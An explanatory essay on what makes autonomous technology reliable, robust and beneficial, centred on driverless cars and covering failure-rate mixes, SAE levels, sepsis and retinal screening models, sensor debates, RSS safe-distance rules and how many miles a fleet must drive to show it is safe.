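# Reliable, robust and beneficial autonomous technology, with driverless cars as the main case

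## What does it mean for a technology to work reliably in varied conditions?

An autonomous technology is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing it moment by moment. Examples include metro trains with nobody in the cab and software that reads medical scans, but the largest public record is for driverless cars, which carry passengers through ordinary city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. That record is hard to interpret. Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California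 ban*, 2026).

Both statements can be true at once. Seeing how takes some care with three words that ordinary speech treats as near-synonyms.

### Reliability, robustness and benefit

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under stated conditions. Robustness is how well that performance holds up when conditions differ from those its makers built or tested it for. Benefit is how much better off people are overall with the system than with whatever they would otherwise have used.

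The first definition covers performance only "under stated conditions", so a technology can be reliable without being robust. An airport shuttle on its own fenced track can be extremely reliable but barely robust, since nobody designed it to cope with a cyclist. Conversely, a delivery robot that tips over once in every fifty trips, on cobbles or asphalt, in rain or sun, is robust because conditions hardly change its performance, but it is unreliable.

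Benefit is distinct from reliability and robustness. A hospital alarm that is always right, in every ward, does no good if it sounds only after the nurse has noticed the problem. A screening tool that misses one case in ten might do a great deal of good in a district with no eye doctor, where patients would otherwise go unscreened. Whether a system is beneficial therefore depends on facts outside it, such as who else is available and what people do with its output.

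A failure rate has meaning only once someone has defined which events count as failures and where they are counted. For a driverless taxi, a failure could be a crash, a crash with an injury, a wrong turn into a closed lane, or a stop that blocks an ambulance. According to Waymo, the freeway incidents behind the California order involved no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would leave them out, even if they alarmed nearby road crews.

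### How the mix of conditions sets the failure rate

The "where" can be put into a formula. Suppose an analyst sorts every mile that a fleet drives into kinds of condition: dry streets by day, heavy rain, roadworks and so on. Write $w_i$ for the share of all miles that falls in condition $i$, and $f_i$ for the number of failures per million miles in that condition. The overall failure rate is then

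$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where the shares $w_i$ add up to 1. It is a weighted average, and the weights describe the world the machine drives in while the rates describe the machine.

Suppose a car fails once per million miles in ordinary conditions and 20 times per million miles in hard ones. If 97% of its miles are ordinary and 3% are hard, its overall rate is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.57 failures per million miles. If the same car, with the same software, moves to a place where 10% of the miles are hard, the rate rises to 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.9, almost twice as high.

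Which repair helps more also depends on the mix of ordinary and hard miles. With 3% hard miles, halving the failure rate in ordinary conditions brings the total down to about 1.09, while halving it in hard conditions brings it down to 1.27. With 10% hard miles, halving the ordinary rate gives 2.45 and halving the hard rate gives 1.9. So an engineering team that tunes its car to a place with 3% hard miles will reasonably put off the repair that would help most in a place with 10%.

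An equally hypothetical human driver fails twice per million miles in ordinary conditions and four times in hard ones. If 3% of miles are hard, the human's overall rate is 2.06 and the car looks about a quarter safer, even though it fails five times as often as the human on the hard miles. If 10% are hard, the human's rate rises only to 2.2, while the car's is 2.9, so the car is worse overall too. In the 3% case, a company could correctly say the car is safer on average, and a regulator concerned about people exposed to hard conditions could correctly say it is more dangerous there.

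We can't infer Waymo's actual figures from this toy example, but its formula shows what to ask about any published rate, starting with which conditions had a weight of zero. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) estimates that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to police was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes interstates and freeways for both groups because driverless Waymos did not use them in the years studied, 2021 to 2024. The result is good evidence about city streets but gives no estimate for freeways.

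The rates $f_i$ also change over time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven a few years ago partly reflect a system that no longer exists. The rates also depend on how the analyst chooses the categories. Grouping snow, roadworks and a police traffic stop together as "hard" gives a single rate that may not be accurate for any of them.

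### Choosing the conditions

The formula suggests that a machine's makers can reduce how often it fails either by lowering its failure rate in each condition or by changing the weights, keeping the machine away from conditions it handles badly.

The second way is much older. Driverless vehicles have run for decades as people movers and airport shuttles, as SAE (2021), an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, points out in J3016, its guide to the vocabulary of driving automation. They follow a fixed course, enclosed by physical barriers that keep everyone else out and protect them from weather and outside events. Driverless metros work the same way. The trains are reliable because the track is closed. This removes most of the situations that would call for judgement, so the control system can be fairly simple. But the service can run only on such a track, and the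 trains' good record is no reason to think their controls could handle a street.

A driverless car's makers design it to work in a particular set of conditions, which SAE calls its operational design domain. These conditions include roads, places, speeds, weather and hours. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a seaport along set roads to a warehouse 30 miles away. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though SAE notes that a company may also set them for business reasons, such as revenue or how much risk it will accept.

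### The SAE levels

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, which depend on what the human and the system each do. SAE defines driving as everything a driver does in real time, including steering, controlling speed, watching and reacting to the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The "fallback" is the response needed when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

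| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one or the other) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
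| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 car may steer itself and keep its distance for hours, but a person has to supervise it throughout and is still the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software do all the driving while switched on, and SAE calls them an automated driving system. At Level 3, someone must still be ready to take over when the system signals them to, but Level 4 doesn't require this. If a Level 4 freeway system reaches the end of the freeway and the person in the front seat is asleep, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. This ability also makes driverless operation possible, meaning a trip with no human driver in the vehicle. Teoh and colleagues describe Level 4 as the highest level that companies have deployed, and Waymo's taxis are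 Level 4.

Levels 4 and 5, the last two rows of the table, divide the work between person and machine in the same way, but a Level 4 system has a limited operational design domain and a Level 5 system has an unlimited one. By SAE's definition, a Level 5 system can drive anywhere on the roads of its region of the world, in all conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its maker cannot exclude night, rain or a particular city. But the car may pull over and wait in conditions where a competent person would also stop driving, such as a white-out snowstorm, flooded roads or glare ice.

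Full autonomy means driving without human help wherever and whenever a competent person could drive. This corresponds to Level 5 on the SAE scale, except that SAE allows remote assistance at Levels 4 and 5. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car advice or approval without steering it. SAE allows this because the system still does the driving. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it thinks the popular usage obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

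SAE warns against treating its levels of driving automation as a ranking of quality, though people often do. A Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than a Level 4 people mover that runs behind barriers. The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of what it designed the system to do, because SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish one. A system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 when it meets one road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard is still Level 4. A company could therefore truthfully call a car Level 5 based on its design intent without showing how well it drives. The level specifies who is responsible for which part of the driving, and evidence about performance has to come from elsewhere.

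### Leaving the domain safely

Defining the conditions in which a car can drive helps only if the car stays within them. According to *Defining the operating environment*, by researchers at the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by stopping.

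ISO and SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a joint edition of J3016, calls the safe stop a minimal risk condition. It defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or a system may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. At best, the car switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help, but in a worse case it stops in its lane. "Minimal" means the least risk available at that moment, given the fault and the surroundings, which may still be considerable on a fast road with no shoulder.

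Detection is arguably the most difficult of York's requirements. Some limits are easy to check, since the car can use a clock to determine whether it is night and a map to determine whether it has reached the edge of town. Other limits depend on conditions that come and go. SAE gives the example of a system that needs visible lane markings and reaches a stretch where they have faded. The system may continue for a while by following its map or the vehicle ahead, and it has to determine when the gap has become too long. The software therefore has to recognise strange situations even though those situations may confuse it.

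The list of conditions will also be incomplete. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard on how to write such lists, distinguishes the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the set of real-world conditions where the system has to work once deployed. ISO's committee states that in practice no description of the design domain will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain. It asks developers to draw the boundary in objective terms and to give the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses that boundary. In the formula, some weight therefore always falls on unlisted conditions, whose failure rate nobody has measured.

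### When a tool moves from development to the clinic

Hospitals offer a well-documented example of what happens when people use a tool in many different places and no one has specified where it works.

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it. Such models are usually judged by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who later develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

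Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. In a field study at the University of Michigan, Andrew Wong and others found an AUC of 0.63. The model identified only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* repeats these figures as a warning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined external tests with a total cohort of 922,754 and found a similar AUC of 0.65, with results that varied between hospitals far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists separate tests with AUCs from 0.83 down to 0.47, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

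That spread is an example of poor robustness. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list several possible causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the doctor's judgment.

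In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had all tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, similar to or higher than what Epic had reported. The old model's AUC, measured by running it silently on the same patients, was 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement came in part from tuning the model to each health system.

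The sites still differed a good deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm threshold had to be a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A Michigan hospital that used Atlanta's threshold would miss many more patients with the same software. The site with the highest AUC also didn't have the most trustworthy alarms. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. Sepsis was rarer among the Cleveland patients, so false alarms made up more of the total. The share of correct alarms depends on the mix of patients, much as a driverless car's average performance depends on the mix of miles it drives.

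Across the four systems, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check the model locally and to silence repeat alerts. They measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, so their study doesn't show whether patients did better as a result. A nurse who gets too many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, and then a more accurate model brings little benefit.

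Eye screening has faced the same difficulty, with more encouraging results. Google built software to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can end in blindness, from photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand and found that the clinics' surroundings and social circumstances affected how well the software performed. Later results from Thailand's national screening programme were strong. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the system caught 91.4% of people with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 95.4% of people without it (its specificity). In southern India, a system from Google and its sister company Verily has screened more than 600,000 people, some of them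 in remote areas without an ophthalmologist. Its evaluators still checked it after launch. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* explains that results can shift when staff take the pictures differently, a camera's calibration changes or the mix of patients changes.

*From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies of software that grades eye photographs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% "among gradable images". Both percentages exclude patients whose photographs the software could not grade, and those patients still need someone to examine their eyes. Not grading blurred photographs lowers the software's error rate, just as a careful driverless car lowers its error rate by not driving in a snowstorm.

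## How does a driverless car work, and how is it prepared for situations it has not met?

A driverless car in moving traffic cannot leave a decision unmade, whereas eye-screening software can leave a blurred photograph ungraded because a nurse can take another or refer the patient. If a cyclist swerves round a parked van, the car's software has to compute a speed and a path within a fraction of a second, from whatever its sensors have picked up.

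### One decision, from sensors to brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres per second. A van is parked across the bike lane ahead, and a cyclist in that lane is 8 metres away from the van, riding towards it at 5 metres per second.

The software must first locate the car. Before Waymo opens in a new area, it maps the streets in detail, including lane markers, kerbs and crosswalks. Waymo explains on its website that GPS can lose its signal, so the car finds its position by matching live sensor readings to this map. The map also shows fixed features, such as where the bike lane ends, which leaves more computing power for whatever is new on the street, in this case the van.

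The car carries three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and detail, such as the state of a traffic light or a cyclist's hand signal. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and three-dimensional shape of whatever they hit. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed well and works through rain, fog or dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo's sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, whose overlapping views reach up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024).

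Perception software turns these readings into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and speed. Here the list has a stationary van and a moving cyclist. Prediction software then estimates what each will do next. The cyclist will reach the van in 1.6 seconds and may brake or swing out into the car's lane, and the software assigns a probability to each. Waymo (2019) describes a similar real case, in which its software predicted that a cyclist would leave the bike lane to get round a parked trailer.

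The planning software compares possible paths for the car, such as holding its speed, dropping back or moving left, and scores them for collision risk, legality and comfort. In this case it would probably slow the car to let the cyclist in. Control software converts the chosen path into steering and braking. The sequence repeats many times a second, so if the cyclist stops behind the van, the car can speed up again.

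Engineers call this design modular because each component does one job and passes on the result. They can test each component alone and trace a mistake to its source. If the car passes the cyclist too closely, they can check its logs to see whether the perception component missed the cyclist, the prediction component gave the swerve too low a probability, or the planner left too little room.

The weak point is the information the components pass to one another. Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo (2024) point out in their paper *EMMA* that experts define these interfaces in advance, often with particular situations in mind, so they may adapt badly to new ones. If the perception component passes on only a cyclist's position, speed and category, the prediction component cannot take into account that the rider has just glanced over one shoulder.

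### Learning the whole task at once

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. In the simplest kind of training, a computer compares the network's path with the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene, then adjusts all the numbers to shrink the difference. The training can pick up on a cue such as a glance over the shoulder if it helps predict what good drivers did, without an engineer having to decide in advance that it matters.

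Hwang and colleagues built EMMA, a driving model, on top of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. EMMA takes video from cameras all round the car, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and it writes the car's future positions as text coordinates. The only training label it needs is where the car went next, so nobody has to mark each cyclist by hand. Before giving the path, it can also describe the scene, the important objects and what they are likely to do, and state a driving decision. EMMA had the best motion-planning results at the time on nuScenes, a public benchmark of recorded drives. But it could not combine its camera images with lidar or radar, which limited its spatial reasoning, and it needed more computing power than conventional models.

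Another drawback of copying human drivers is that recordings contain few examples of rare events. Each kind of rare event is unusual, but there are so many kinds that together they are common. They are known as the long tail of driving, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes end-to-end models trained by imitation as still brittle in these situations.

NVIDIA's approach to unfamiliar situations is a vision-language-action model, a single system that links camera images, written reasoning and a driving path. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such models as promising for rare and ambiguous scenes, because they start from a large model that already has broad knowledge of the world. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of delivery vans and cyclists may need fewer recorded drives to learn to handle the two together.

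Alpamayo-R1 receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short account of what it will do and which observations justify it, then produces 64 future positions a tenth of a second apart, covering roughly six seconds of driving. NVIDIA's researchers found that its planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that produced only the path. In simulation, it also left the road 35% less often than that version and had 25% fewer close encounters. On a real vehicle, each decision took 99 milliseconds, during which the car in the cyclist example would travel about 1.1 metres.

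The written reasoning can disagree with the path, so it is not always a reliable guide to the decision. NVIDIA's team used an extra stage of training to make the two match and measured a 37% improvement in consistency. They also criticise earlier collections of training examples for vague remarks about being cautious and for explanations that mention events the driver could not yet have observed.

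Spatial judgement is another difficulty. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language-action models train so heavily on text questions and answers that they learn what things are but not enough about where they are to plan a reliable path. They train the vision component on driving-specific perception and give the model visual prompts that follow feasible paths. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for rare driving situations, also has its model describe the spatial layout as well as the driving decision. It grades the resulting path open-loop, meaning against a recording in which other road users do not react to the car.

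Waymo uses a language model but does not rely on it for quick reactions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower one, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, the fast component would find room to pass, but the slower one can signal in favour of turning round. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other people's movements and propose paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own.

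Waymo trains its whole model together, as an end-to-end developer would, but keeps explicit lists of objects and road features inside it so that other software can check the proposed path. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems, which gives its view some weight, but it would also benefit if regulators adopted standards that favour a company with 15 years of testing. Axios considers the question open because better AI might still provide a faster route to self-driving.

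### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

The argument over sensors is older and has more evidence behind it. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces the case for using several sensors to driverless races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. No vehicle finished the 2004 desert course. Five finished in 2005, and the winner, Stanford's Stanley, combined data from laser scanners, a camera and radar into one model of the terrain. Combining sensors became standard practice, but it was expensive. The sensors on the 2007 winner cost more than $250,000.

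Tesla broke with this practice in 2016. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, argued that people drive with their eyes and that road builders design signs and signals for eyes. Tesla's equipment also cost less. Miller puts the sensors and computing on a Waymo car of that period at more than $100,000, against perhaps $2,000 on a Tesla. Cheaper equipment meant more cars on the road collecting training data. Tesla had collected over a billion miles by 2019, and Waymo about 10 million.

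Tesla's executives have since added that the extra sensors help little or even do harm. According to New India Abroad, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said in January 2026 that the cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is extracting it. According to Futurism, Musk has asked which sensor should take priority when lidar or radar disagrees with a camera, and concluded that the ambiguity adds risk.

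Disagreement between sensors can also be useful information. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera detects a stop sign, and lidar can help establish that it is only a reflection in a shop window. A system with only cameras would have to work this out from the image. Fusion software can still resolve a conflict wrongly, so Musk's question is reasonable to ask about any particular design, but that doesn't mean the car would be better off without the second measurement.

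Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras may be enough to roughly match a human driver. But Waymo is aiming well beyond human performance, and Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes him as saying that with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early" for that goal. The disagreement is therefore partly about how safe the cars should be. People drive using their eyes, which shows that vision can support driving as good as a person's, given good enough processing, but not how far cameras can exceed that level.

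Darkness and glare are a practical problem for Tesla's cameras. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on nine crashes involving Tesla's supervised driving system in poor visibility, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect that conditions such as glare had impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. The system was a driver-assistance feature that a person was responsible for supervising, and NHTSA was still questioning Tesla in July 2026.

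Tesla now also runs a taxi service in Austin, Texas. In October 2026 it moved the closing time from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) replies that lidar supplies its own light and works the same at midnight as at noon. For now, Tesla keeps late-night hours outside its operational design domain.

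None of this is a controlled comparison. Thirumalai would not say directly whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, and told Fortune (2025) that the companies lack comparable safety metrics. Extra sensors do not guarantee good driving either. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that suspended its driverless service in 2023, also used lidar and radar.

### Redundancy and its limits

Having several sensors helps a driverless car because they measure different things and because the car can fall back on the others if a leaf covers a camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes having at least two independent subsystems detect every object.

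The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the subsystems fail independently. If two subsystems each miss a cyclist once in 10,000 encounters, independently of each other, both miss together once in 100 million. But if a shared cause, such as spray from a lorry, makes the second subsystem miss one in every hundred cyclists that the first misses, both miss together once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often. Redundancy also doesn't help when every sensor detects a cyclist but the software wrongly predicts the cyclist's next move.

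### Recognising the unfamiliar

A perception network can output a confidence score, and a planner can slow the car when the score falls. This works well for ordinary noise, such as a distant shape that might be a cyclist or a signpost. It works less well for objects unlike anything in the training data, because the score comes from that same training, and the network can give a wrong classification a high score.

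Engineers therefore add separate checks for unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several ways an input can be unfamiliar, using the example of software that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the software's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign that appears often enough in the images. A check of whether the car is in Europe would catch only the Chinese sign.

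The same review explains distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it meets in use. In the most common textbook form, the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the right answer for each input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, when a network trained on daytime pictures is used at night, a cyclist is still a cyclist, but the pixels are very different. Worn sensor mountings or more fog than the designers expected can have the same effect.

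Rarity makes detection difficult, as it did for the sepsis alarms. Suppose a detector flags 99% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be genuine. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, but raising the threshold would make the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes. After a correct alarm, the planner still needs a suitable response. The car can slow down, stop in a minimal risk condition or request remote assistance, but each takes time, and there may not be enough if a cyclist swerves. The crashes NHTSA examined show a simpler failure, in which the software meant to detect impaired vision failed to do so.

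### Practising in simulation

Developers can also have the software practise rare situations. They can do this in a closed-loop simulation, where other road users react to the car. If the simulated car brakes late, a simulated cyclist may wobble or stop. Replaying a recording is less useful because the recorded traffic carries on regardless of what the car does. In the simulation, developers can train the software by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Waymo uses a second AI system, which it calls the Critic, to search both real and simulated driving for poor behaviour. Engineers turn those events into new training examples and check the corrected software in simulation before releasing it.

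Newer simulators use learned world models, networks that generate how a scene will look and change. Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that can continue a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, with artificial camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of video. The Decoder reports that this lets it produce scenes Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, a flooded suburb and an encounter with an elephant.

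Waymo has no recordings of its own to compare with the results for those scenes, so errors in the simulated lidar or in the elephant's behaviour may go unnoticed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected more generally that showing a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of the driving software very accurately does not show that it will do so for a new version. The new version might, very rarely, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion.

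That is mainly an objection to using simulation as proof of safety, which the next section covers. For practice, an imperfect simulated elephant is probably better than none. But people or other software still have to choose which scenes to generate. Waymo holds that simulation and supervised driving cannot replace driverless miles, which bring up situations nobody thought to simulate.

### Rules around the learned planner

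Another approach is to use a separate system to check the learned planner's proposed paths before the car follows them, because the planner will sometimes propose a bad one. Waymo's cars have a layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so it can presumably make mistakes too.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, is a set of explicit rules with a mathematical proof. Its aim is that a car should never cause a crash, since no car can rule out being hit by others. It turns ordinary principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor, into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

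$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

where

- $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car;
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake;
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
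- $u$ is the highest speed the rear car could therefore reach before it brakes;
- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- $b_f$ is the hardest the front car might brake;
- $\max(0, \ldots)$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first term is the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, which is its average speed over the response time multiplied by that time. The second is its stopping distance from speed $u$, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. For example, two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds. If the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² before braking at 5 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the rear car could reach 26 metres per second before it brakes. The minimum gap is then 12.75 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41 metres, compared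 with 50 metres under the two-second rule of thumb.

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car may accelerate by no more than the stated limit during the response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least $b_r$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof shows that a car never hits the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and always responds this way. Later work has checked the mathematics by formal methods. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

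The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The front car must not brake harder than $b_f$ or reverse. The rear car must respond within $\rho$ and brake at least as hard as the guarantee assumes, given the actual road and tyres. Its sensors must also measure the gap and both speeds correctly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that errors in perception can undermine the conditions on which the rules depend. For example, if the car does not detect the cyclist beside the van, it cannot apply the rules to that cyclist.

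Choosing the numbers means trading safety against usefulness. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly, as though it had hit a wall, raises the gap in the example to about 80 metres, and other drivers would keep cutting in. The gap is about 86 metres if a wet road and worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how much they vary with friction, slope, curves, brake wear and the leg strength of the driver in front. They suggest dividing the operational design domain into small parts, each with its own limits. The proof then holds within each part, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the software has identified the right one.

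They also found a case that the formula gets wrong. The formula compares only where the cars stop, which is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear one, as the original proof assumes. If the braking figures are reversed, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5, the rear car's stopping distance is much shorter and the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car keeps closing on the front one during its response time and for about a second afterwards, so it needs a gap of roughly 3 metres to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues add a condition to cover this case.

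### Arguing that the whole car is safe

Each method leaves something uncovered, so developers combine them and write a safety case explaining why they trust the result. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments, tied to a stated use and environment. For the cyclist, a developer might claim that the car leaves riders enough room, divide that into claims about detection, prediction and planning, and support each with test results and stated assumptions, such as a minimum level of street lighting. Engineering standards cover different parts of the argument. ISO 26262 deals with broken hardware and software bugs. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as a working camera that cannot pick out a grey kitten at night. It sorts scenarios into known safe, known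 unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe, and developers are expected to reduce the known unsafe ones and search for the unknown ones. UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, calls for a safety case covering the whole product but sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. The developer has to keep the case up to date after launch, and a new kind of failure on the road may mean that part of the argument was wrong.

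## How many miles does it take to show that a driverless car is safe?

A developer can use miles already driven as evidence in a safety case, but their value depends on how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Deaths are very rare per mile driven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives an American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), a separate count, gives 1.12 for the first half of the year. The 2025 rate is equivalent to about one death for every 9,000 years of driving at 10,000 miles a year.

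### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles and nobody dies. Write $\lambda$ for its true death rate per mile, which nobody knows. The chance that any one mile passes without a death is $1-\lambda$. If every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ miles pass without a death is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

A high $\lambda$ would make the clean record very unlikely. Analysts usually rule out any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda n = -\ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is

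$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate, $\lambda_{\max}$, is about $3/n$ deaths per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3 million miles with no deaths, the bound is one death per million miles, roughly 90 times the human rate, so a fleet with that record could still be extremely dangerous.

Rearranged, the rule gives the distance a fleet needs to drive, $n = 3/\lambda$. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

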